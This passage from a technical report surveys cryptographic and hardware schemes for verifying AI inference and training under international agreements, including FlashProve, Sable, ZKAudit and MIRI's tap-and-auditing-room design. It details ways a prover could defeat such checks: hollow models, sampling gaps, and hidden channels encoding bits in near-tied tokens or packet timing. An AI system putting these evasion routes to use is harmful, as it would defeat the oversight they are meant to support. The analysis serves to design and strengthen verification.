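The last step needs only one value of $W$ and one of $X$. The prover justifies the value of $W$ with the commitment. $X$ came from the previous layer of the model, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works backwards, layer by layer, from the model's answer to the prompt, which the verifier already has. In practice, the prover calculates the verifier's random numbers itself, hashing everything it has sent so far to get each one. This prevents it from choosing convenient numbers, and the finished proof is a file that anyone can check later.

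### Lookup tables and hidden values

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a model also rounds numbers and applies functions such as exponentials. For these steps, both systems use tables that list each allowed input with its output. If the rule were to divide by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, the table would contain the pair (57, 4). The prover has to show that every pair it used is in the table. Sable first turns each pair into a single number, and then proves that

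$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha-f_i}=\sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha-t_j},$$

where the $f_i$ are the pairs the prover used, the $t_j$ are the pairs in the table, $m_j$ is how often the prover used pair $j$, and $\alpha$ is a random number. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every $\alpha$. Sable checks these sums with sumcheck as well, and there are a lot of them to check. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups in a model with 32 billion parameters.

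So far the method doesn't keep the weights secret. In the example, the verifier learned that $W(2,3)=19$, which is an equation in the four weights:

$$2w_1-3w_2-4w_3+6w_4=19.$$

Three more equations like it would usually be enough to work out all four weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a full-size model's weights in the same way, because Sable is not zero-knowledge. The standard remedy is to pad the weights with secret random numbers before committing to them, and to mask the prover's later messages with more random numbers. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights.

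Each proof opens some entries of the committed list, however, and the random numbers used as padding can hide only a limited number of them. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. With 24 requests per batch, as in Anthropic's tests, the prover can handle at most about 16.5 million requests before it needs a new commitment.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, in a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Solberg.

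| Task | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Prover, once per 16 million requests or so | 39 minutes |
| Download the commitment | Verifier, once | 6.5 MB |
| Prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each | Prover, on one H100 | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Send one proof | Prover | about 19 MB |
| Check one proof | Verifier, on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |

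The prover needs only one GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory, because it loads the model one part at a time. Each request takes about nine seconds in a batch of 24 but 58.8 seconds on its own, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares its name with the Llama model.

Llama 4 Maverick is big enough to be a realistic test of speed, but anyone can download its weights, so it did not test secrecy. FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it in its Claude services, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

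Proving is very expensive compared with ordinary use. Anthropic compared it with vLLM reading the same amount of text as a prompt on eight H100s. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time overall, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. No company would accept that for every answer, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the prover had to prove one request in 10,000, the extra GPU time would be

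$$\frac{72}{10{,}000}\approx 0.7\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{94}{10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

Most of the confidential-computing tests found larger losses than this. The true share would probably be smaller still, because writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one.

A service that answers 100 million requests a day, each about 1,000 tokens, would have to produce 10,000 proofs a day, or one for every 10,000 requests. One H100 would take about 26 hours to generate them, so two would be enough. The proofs would fill 190 GB. One thread checks a proof almost as fast as 24 threads working together, so the verifier would save time by giving each thread its own proof, and 24 threads might then check a day's proofs in under three hours. At that rate of sampling, one commitment would cover 165 billion requests, so the cap on proofs would hardly matter. The provider would have to commit to a log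 of all its answers before learning which ones to prove.

### How much one matching token proves

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. It confirms that the integer version of the model ranks this token highest. But a different model might produce the same token, as nearly any model would after "the capital of France is".

Honest providers can also fail the check, because they serve their models in floating-point arithmetic and the proof covers a slightly different integer version. Solberg reports that the integer version and the 16-bit model had different top choices at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

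Suppose a cheaper model picks the same token as the registered one 70% of the time, and an honest provider passes 92% of checks. In 10,000 checks, the honest provider would fail about 800 times. A provider that always used the cheaper model would fail about 3,000 times and would be easy to catch. But a provider that used it for only 5% of requests would fail about 910 times. The extra 110 failures are fewer than the 260 that separate the two sets of texts in Anthropic's measurements, so the verifier couldn't tell cheating from a change in what customers asked about.

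Checking whole replies would be stronger, and Anthropic found that it took no measurable extra time, but it also makes the mismatch worse. According to Ticong, none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched the integer model's top choice at every position. This is expected, because at a mismatch rate of 7% per token, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts if mismatches were independent. FlashProve has an alternative rule that tolerates some deviation. A reply that passes this rule is plausible for the registered model, but the proof no longer shows how the provider produced it. The verifier would have to decide how much deviation to allow, and a generous limit could let a similar model pass.

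The prototype also works only on mixture-of-experts models, and 1,024 tokens is much shorter than many conversations. Commercial chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that random choice. If a provider cuts a reply short, a proof of the shortened reply will still pass.

### What the prover still gives away

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. The verifier learns how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how many experts it uses. Anthropic doesn't share these details even with METR.

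The verifier also needs to see the prompt and the answer, so checking a sample of customer traffic would mean reading what customers wrote. Inspectors could avoid this by sending their own questions through ordinary accounts and asking for the proofs afterwards, as long as the provider couldn't recognise the accounts. System prompts are another problem, because the model reads them too. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve makes no provision for hidden instructions or hidden reasoning.

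The time it takes to make a proof may also leak information about the weights. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but did not address it in the current version, according to Infobae. In an inspection, the prover could reduce the leak by handing over all its proofs at fixed times. Song describes a less obvious leak, which occurs when an honest provider can't prove an answer because of a rounding mismatch. These failures depend on the model's hidden values, so enough of them would reveal something about those values.

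Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same protocol. It provides two verifiers, a slow one written in Lean and one in C++ for everyday use, which agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the program that makes the proofs has not been formally checked. An error there could reveal the weights, for example by using the same random numbers twice, but it would not help anyone cheat, since the verifier would still reject a false proof. According to Song, the Lean proofs also don't yet cover the secrecy of batches, which FlashProve depends on for its speed. A developer with valuable weights would therefore want much more scrutiny of this code before running it.

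Finally, a proof only links an answer to a commitment, so somebody the verifier trusts has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the approved model. An evaluator could then compare the commitment from its own tests with the one from the public service, as it would compare hashes from enclaves. But the random padding makes a new commitment to the same weights look completely different from the old one, so each renewal would need either a new test or a further proof that the weights hadn't changed.

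### From minutes to seconds

In 2024, zkLLM could prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes. Earlier in 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) still called such proofs prohibitively slow, at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They proposed checking samples of the computation instead. The table compares how many tokens the main systems prove per second, calculated from their reported times where necessary.

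| System | Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2.6 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | about 17 billion | 0.02 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | up to 31 billion | 53–77 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 17 billion | 110 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 41–65 |

VerInf is the closest comparison because it used the same model as FlashProve. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae. FlashProve needs less than a minute for a single request of that length. The two systems may have run on different hardware, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 900 times. By Solberg's figures, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it used a newer GPU.

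Attestable is a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's results as early measurements on one H100, with a context window of up to 16,000 tokens. If Gemma uses all 31 billion of its parameters for each token, Attestable's system does about as much work per second as FlashProve and handles much longer texts. But the company hasn't published its code or a security analysis, so outsiders can't check these claims.

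Sable is open source and covers more of what a customer receives. A single proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and any random choices, which must follow from a number fixed in advance. Sable handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On one Blackwell workstation GPU, proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 135 MiB, about seven times the size of FlashProve's, and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

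Solberg avoids the mismatch with floating-point arithmetic by having the server run the integer model for customers as well. With 32 requests at a time, his software generated tokens at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version. The model was also slightly worse than the 16-bit original. It answered 81.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and it chose a different next token at 13.7% of positions in a sample of text. An agreement could require developers to serve approved models this way, but they would lose some speed and quality on every request, even though only a few requests would be checked.

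Because Sable is not zero-knowledge, Solberg recommends it only for open models. Several methods that need less computation have the same weakness. In *Maverick*, the client checks the server's matrix products itself, so the server does no extra work. But for Llama 4, the client has to store a 2.1 GB table that is part of the model's weights. Other methods compare fingerprints of the values inside the model and, as Song notes, work only if the verifier has the weights.

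*FlashProve-Next* tries to keep the weights hidden while the model runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It is an unreviewed preprint, and its only author, Song, is an independent researcher. In this design, the server runs normally and records the intermediate values. It later proves that a random sample of the steps was computed correctly, allowing a small rounding error in each. Errors don't build up because every step starts from the recorded values. Tests on almost 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models produced no false alarms.

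Checking only samples weakens the guarantee. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. To lower that limit to a tenth, the prover would have to prove 2,073 samples instead of 315. The experiments so far are also small. The largest model for which Song proved full replies with the intended number of samples has 0.6 billion parameters, and the whole process took about 103 times as long as writing the reply. A test on a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples, compared with 153 for the smaller model. Until other cryptographers have examined the design, it suggests that the mismatch might be solvable, but is weaker evidence that Song has solved it.

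### What the other chips were doing

A valid proof shows that the prover has a record of calculations leading from the prompt to the answer with the committed weights. Song describes this as a claim about possessing such a record, "not about which GPU executed what", so the proof doesn't have to come from the machine that served the customer, or even from the same country. In the earlier example, two H100s could produce each day's 10,000 proofs while 100,000 other chips trained a forbidden model, and every proof would pass.

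Anthropic suggests that proofs could support an agreement under which companies may serve only approved models. The proofs could show that the sampled answers came from an approved model, but not that the company wasn't also running an unapproved model for its own staff or for the army.

Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help regulators confirm that a company uses a promised amount of computing power for a particular purpose. In principle, a sample of proofs from a committed log could show that the prover had done at least a certain amount of work, which would leave fewer chip-hours for anything else. But the verifier can't see the weights. Song cites research on an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a nominally large model contains zeros or simple patterns that make most of the computation trivial. A state could register such a model, report the chip-hours that a real model of that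 size would need, and use the chip-hours it saved for training. It could also log the same request a million times but do the calculation only once.

To rule out a secret training run, the verifier would have to connect the answers in the log to particular chips, perhaps with network taps or power meters, and then account for the rest. It could not demand a proof of everything, because proving work takes 72 times the GPU time of doing it. Proving all the work of a 100,000-chip data centre would take about 7 million more chips, whose work the verifier would also have to check.

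## Zero-knowledge audits of training data and test scores

A FlashProve proof starts from finished weights. It shows that a committed model gave a certain answer, but not which data the model learned from or how much computation its training used. An agreement could easily depend on those facts, for instance if it capped the size of a training run or banned laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses from training data.

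To show compliance with such a rule, the developer would have to prove how the weights came about. Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of examples, a "backward pass" works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and the weights then change slightly. If $G$ is this step, $W_t$ the weights and $B_t$ the batch, the developer has to prove that

$$W_{t+1}=G(W_t,B_t)\quad\text{for every step } t=0,1,\dots,T-1,$$

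where every batch comes from a committed dataset and $W_T$ is the committed model. The verifier also has to accept the starting point $W_0$, which could be a set of public random numbers. Otherwise the developer could start from a model it had secretly trained on forbidden data, and prove only a few harmless steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, considers training much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for so long, often involves randomness, and carries its results from one step to the next.

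### ZKAudit: private answers about the data

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an early system of this kind, called ZKAudit. Its first stage ties the model to its data:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and proves each step, one batch at a time.
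4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, an auditor sends the developer a program that reads the data and the weights to answer a question. The developer runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that the program used the committed data and weights. For example, a program can check whether a photographer's picture was in the training set by comparing it with every training image and reporting whether any is too similar.

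Rounding was a particular obstacle. Training changes weights by tiny amounts, and earlier proof systems rounded down, which would turn a change of 0.7 units into no change at all. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. To prove that $b$ is $a/c$ correctly rounded, the developer shows that there is a remainder $r$ for which

$$2a+c=2bc+r,\qquad 0\le r<2c.$$

For 7/10, this gives $b=1$ and $r=4$. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, better rounding raised the accuracy of three models by 10–11 percentage points.

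The team tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small system that recommends films. Depending on the precision, it took 48–328 seconds to prove a training step on a single picture with the full-size classifier, and 3–24 seconds to prove one on a single example with the recommender. A verifier could check each proof in about 10 milliseconds. Accuracy barely suffered:

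| Pictures | Accuracy with ZKAudit | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flowers | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Cars | 49.8% | 50.4% |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that proving the training of an image classifier could cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. They ran the full training but only calculated what the proofs for the whole run would cost.

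The copyright audit cost $108 for 1,020 flower pictures, or about 10 cents each. At that price, searching a billion documents would cost about $100 million. Random sampling would be much cheaper, but it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden document. A developer could also evade the similarity test by translating or encoding a forbidden text, and the proof would still be valid.

ZKAudit hides the weights and the data but not the architecture. Each training example has its own public commitment, so outsiders also learn how many examples there are. An auditor who could ask about one document after another would gradually learn from the answers what was in the dataset, so an agreement would have to limit the questions.

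### Proving a test score

An agreement might instead limit what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could prove a model's score on a public test without revealing its weights. The developer runs the test, makes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so a customer can later ask the developer to prove that an answer came from the tested model.

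Because this simple bundle reveals all the model's answers, South and colleagues suggest a further proof that would check the whole bundle and reveal the score but not the answers. The general type of architecture would still be visible.

Their largest model, part of an image generator, had only about 1.07 million parameters and took 142 seconds per proof. Proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key file. Two years later, FlashProve could prove a token from a model 1.6 million times larger in about a minute. Model size is therefore no longer the main objection to proving test scores.

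To stop developers from training on the test questions, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the developer to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, so a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. These are timings of separate operations, and a complete proof would take longer.

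Although its name refers to a proof of training, the system proves only how the finished model performs. Performance can still provide a clue about the training data, since a model that predicts a certain text unusually well may have memorised it during training. Checking this takes much less work than searching the whole dataset, but it gives only weak evidence, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it, or memorise a famous passage from quotations elsewhere.

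In all these schemes, the developer runs the test and sees the questions, so an evaluator could use each set of questions only once. The enclave tests of Gemini, by contrast, hid the questions from Google.

### The largest models trained under proof

Proofs of training have improved much more slowly than proofs of single answers. *zkDL* (2023) proved a training step for a network of 10 million parameters in under a second, but it used a simplified measure of error that is unusual for classifiers. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) made each proof also confirm the one before it, so the verifier has to check only the last proof. That check takes 130 milliseconds however long the training was. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) used a similar method for a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads text one character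 at a time.

Other projects prove only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on called an adapter.

| System | What it trains | Size of the model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | All weights | 10 million | Under 1 second for 64 examples |
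| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All weights | 10 million | 15 minutes for 16 examples |
| Li and Fan | All weights | 12 million | 70 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | Adapter only | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter only | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |

The largest published model with all its weights trained under such a proof therefore seems to be Li and Fan's, with 12 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* used a model with 13 billion, but its result is weaker because almost all those weights stay fixed and the proof doesn't show where they came from. The proof also covers only one training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combined the proofs of 10,000 steps into one in under nine minutes, but generating those proofs would take about two days at 17 seconds each.

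Memory is part of the difficulty, because the prover must account for every intermediate value in both the forward and backward passes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

### How far that is from a frontier run

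Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient comparison because in 2024 Meta published how it trained the model. The model has about 34,000 times as many parameters as Li and Fan's network.

The gap in computation is wider, because a frontier model also learns from far more text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose Li and Fan's prover ran for a whole year, long enough for 450,000 steps, and each step covered 1,000 characters. It would have proved about

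$$6\times(1.2\times10^{7})\times10^{3}\times(4.5\times10^{5})\approx3\times10^{16}$$

operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8\times10^{25}$, a figure quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. That is about a billion times more, or nine orders of magnitude. The number of characters per step is a guess, but ten times as many would still leave eight. A year at the speed of *zkDL* would leave about eight and a half. Today's largest runs are probably further away still.

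More machines would speed up proving, so the ratio of proving compute to training compute matters more than the speed of one prover. Xia and colleagues put that ratio at about 1,000 to one for *VeriLoRA*. Meta trained its model on 16,384 H100s, so at the same ratio, proving the run as fast as Meta trained it would take about 16 million GPUs. Baker and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher estimate for training, about 500,000 to one.

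### A plan for proving frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that verification could instead add less than 10% to the cost of a frontier run. They would prove only a random sample of the work:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture and the training step.
2. It sets up the GPUs so that anyone who repeats a step gets exactly the same numbers.
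3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to invent records of work that never took place.
4. The auditor later picks a step, and some of the numbers in it, at random. The developer reruns the step and proves that those numbers follow from the committed ones.

Proving every multiplication in a step would take roughly 100,000 times as much work. The sample consists of 4,605 numbers from each matrix product. If 1% of a product's numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. Errors that affect a much smaller share could go undetected.

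The plan also avoids two weaknesses of FlashProve. The proof follows the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, so there is no mismatch with an integer version, and the architecture stays secret except for its number of layers and approximate size. Each proof would also carry a running total of operations, so a developer that passed an agreed limit could no longer produce a valid proof.

Most of the figures are projections for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B at a cost of $100 million:

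| Part of the plan | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% extra time | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software |
| Total burden on training | About 2–10% | Sum of the two |
| Proving a sample from every layer of one step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
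| All checks during the run | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Calculated for an example mix of checks |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

Even the measured overhead may not hold for a large run. It grew from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. The test used eight GPUs in one server and did not use tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, the available settings for making results repeatable cut communication speed between GPUs by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a custom program to solve this, but nobody has written one.

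The proof itself is a bigger uncertainty. When they published the plan, nobody had proved the backward pass of even a million-parameter language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. They call this their riskiest milestone and say failure could force them to redesign the whole protocol. The plan also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or runs spread over several data centres, which are all increasingly common at the frontier.

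Storage would be another burden, because the weights take up 810 gigabytes at each step. Keeping the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. To let the auditor pick any of 100,000 steps, the developer would have to keep 81 petabytes, or save the weights less often and rerun the training between saved copies.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) leaves out zero-knowledge proofs because they are usually too slow. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and occasionally reruns a step to check it. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. That model is about 170 times larger than Li and Fan's, but the method protects much less. The verifier needs the starting state and the finished model, and the checking program runs on the developer's own machine, protected from tampering only by having its code deliberately scrambled. That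 may be enough for scientists who publish their weights anyway. A state that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to run the checks on a machine that neither side could secretly alter or copy from.

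## Checking AI work without a jointly trusted chip: the MIRI design

Naci Cankaya thinks rival states should stop looking for a machine they both trust. His working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes that each side rely on its own computer and that a result leave the building only if the computers agree. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He published the draft in 2026 partly to provoke specialists into correcting it, and many of its questions are for them.

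Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its companies to hide a violation, and that the verifier is a government working with all its companies to steal weights, code and training data. He also wants a system that works with existing AI chips, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

### The case against a shared chip

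A state can't easily prove that a processor contains nothing hidden. Researchers have sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The circuits and layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. A software update can't repair such sabotage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

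Nuclear arms control provides some experience with jointly trusted hardware. The CIVET system analysed warheads' radiation data using simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed the inspectors only whether the warhead passed. But according to Cankaya's draft, three decades of such work have produced no jointly trusted electronics more complex than a very minimal chip. This is good evidence that a jointly trusted AI processor isn't feasible, but weaker evidence against a simple shared device, such as one that only calculates hashes. Cankaya replies that even a device that reads light from a fibre needs a sophisticated signal processor, which would be hard to trust.

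### One request, from the user to the verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The chips that answer are in a sealed-off unit of a few hundred, and every data link in or out passes through a network tap. A gateway has already removed the encryption that protected the request on the internet. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The request enters the unit and the answer comes out in small packets, mixed up with file transfers, maintenance commands and other people's conversations.
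2. The tap hashes the packets in groups. It does not know where one message ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel down a fibre that splits in two, and both sides store them.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way link to the auditing environment, which is on the prover's own site.
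6. The prover feeds in the matching records, the relevant part of the manifest and the settings needed to repeat the work.
7. Each side's computer reassembles the messages, checks them against the hashes and runs the request through the model again. It also checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer broke any rules.
8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides. For a clean record, it need contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

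The verifier never sees the contract or the summary, and no secret record leaves the site, even encrypted. A few thousand random checks are enough to detect cheating in 0.1% of the records, however large the data centre is.

Cankaya keeps the tap simple. It runs on fixed circuits with no software, which leaves very little for an attacker to exploit. It doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives. The drawback is that the verifier can't tell a chatbot's answer from a file transfer without the prover's manifest. Lying in the manifest would be risky for the prover, because the auditing environment compares it with the traffic itself.

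The prover would have to store a lot of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The usual format for sending answers adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so outgoing traffic would be roughly 80 gigabytes a second, or 7 petabytes a day. If the prover could recreate the packaging exactly, it could store only the tokens, which at four bytes each would take about 140 terabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to cost very little compared with the data centre.

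The prover fails the audit outright if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the repeated run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' outputs don't match one another, no result leaves the room. The last two cases lead to an investigation, and Cankaya leaves its rules to the negotiators.

### Three computers in a sealed room

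The auditing environment would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one supplied by a third party. The installation might fit in three racks. The clusters should have different suppliers, parts and software, because an attacker who found a flaw common to all three could make them all report the same false result.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, but the draft treats any processor that a state did not make domestically as untrusted. Few countries can make leading AI chips, so Cankaya divides each cluster into a simple trusted computer and a set of powerful, untrusted chips. The trusted computer withholds the prover's claimed answer and sends the chips only the inputs. The chips run the model, and the trusted computer compares their answer with the claimed one. A sabotaged chip can't copy an answer it did not receive, so it has to do the calculation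 correctly to pass. The trusted computer only has to do simple jobs such as comparing data and checking signatures, which an older domestic chip could probably handle.

Both sides would sign a program before the clusters ran it, so the prover would see the verifier's tests, which an enclave could have kept hidden. This matters little for old records, because the prover committed to their hashes before it knew what the test would be. The verifier could even run a better test on last year's records. But it could use each set of exam questions for a model only once, because the prover would then have seen them.

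### How splitters and one-way links expose every message

A fibre splitter is a piece of glass. The simplest kind is two fibres with their cores fused, so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter has no electronics in which to hide a program, and either side can examine it under a microscope. A one-way link is almost as simple, with a laser but no detector at the sending end and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. The prover can add splitters to check that no light travels the wrong way.

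A splitter on the fibre that carries hashes from the tap to the verifier gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover already knows what the hashes should be, so it would notice a single extra bit. The tap could still hide a message in the way it sends the hashes, for instance by delaying some of them slightly or varying the wavelength of the light. To prevent this, the prover turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again from its own laser, at times of its own choosing, so that only the ones and zeros reach the verifier.

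The prover could now change the hashes on the way through, so a second splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it sent. The result from the auditing environment leaves the same way. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, but both have to be sure that nobody has added another cable.

The verifier has a similar problem with the traffic that leaves the data centre. Internet packets contain fields that are supposed to be random, such as the number that starts a connection, and a cheating prover could fill them with pieces of a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites these fields with fresh random numbers. But whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them, so both sides choose. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway compares them digit by digit,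 writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

$$0110\oplus1011=1101.$$

If either side chose at random, the other can't control the result.

### A leak budget

Some information may leak despite all this, perhaps as a faint radio signal or as tiny changes in power use. In the auditing environment, the danger for the prover is that the verifier's machines work directly on weights, training data and customers' messages. If a secret takes up $S$ bytes and leaks at $r$ bits a second, it escapes in

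$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The table compares three secrets.

| Secret | Size | Time to escape at 1,000 bits a second | Highest leak rate that would protect it for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 200 GB | 51 years | 5,000 bits a second |
| Short description of a training method | 4 kB | 32 seconds | 9 bits a day |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.26 seconds | 26 bits a year |

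Four kilobytes is about 600 words, enough to describe a useful training method. Limiting the output rate therefore protects weights far better than it protects ideas. A leak rate that is safe for the weights would have to fall by a factor of 50 million to protect the training method equally well.

Cankaya considers it much more realistic to push hidden channels in the main data centre below kilobits a second than to eliminate them. He bases this on MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). He is much stricter about the auditing environment, where he thinks a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. That room is small, so the prover could guard it with extreme caution.

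Permitted results also use up some of the budget. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and normally almost none, since nearly every honest record passes. But a verifier could write a program whose verdicts revealed a secret file one bit at a time. With 3,000 verdicts a day, the verifier would have the whole training method in 11 days, so the prover has to read every program before signing it.

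The verifier's computer could also disagree with the others on purpose. The draft counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. One bit seems too low if the verifier can see which check failed. With 3,000 checks a day, the choice of which one to spoil carries $\log_2 3000\approx 11.6$ bits, so one fault a day could reveal an encryption key in just over three weeks. If the room released only a single combined result each day, a fault would carry at most one bit. Leaking the key would then take more than eight months, and leaking the training method would take 88 years.

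The verifier needs to account separately for data the prover might smuggle out of its own data centre. A prover that secretly trained a model there would have to get the weights past the taps. Cankaya and colleagues use worst-case assumptions to estimate how much data could still leak through several hidden channels. The last column applies their figures to a 200 GB model.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to move 200 GB |
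|---|---|---|
| Small choices in the text that the model writes | 40 million bits a second for 200,000 GPUs | 11 hours |
| Number of packets sent every 10 milliseconds | 1,900 bits a second on one 100-gigabit link | 27 years |
| Answers cut short by fake hardware failures | about 1,000 bits a day for 200,000 GPUs | millions of years |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the gateway would also send a fixed number of packets from each connection in a fixed order.

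Even the slow channels could carry a short result, such as the conclusion of a secret military analysis. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the verifier would need other evidence of what the chips were doing. Their gateway also doesn't stop hidden messages from entering the data centre, so the prover could send instructions for a secret job inside ordinary-looking requests.

### Why repeated runs differ

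The largest hidden channel exists because an honest repeat doesn't always give exactly the same answer. As with FlashProve, the cause is rounding, which can vary with the number of requests a GPU is handling at once. This slightly changes the likelihood of each possible next token. The change usually makes no difference, but if "big" and "large" are almost tied, it can decide which word the model writes.

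When two words are nearly tied, a verifier that accepts either one lets the prover choose between them. The prover could write "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, sending one bit of a message at each near-tie.

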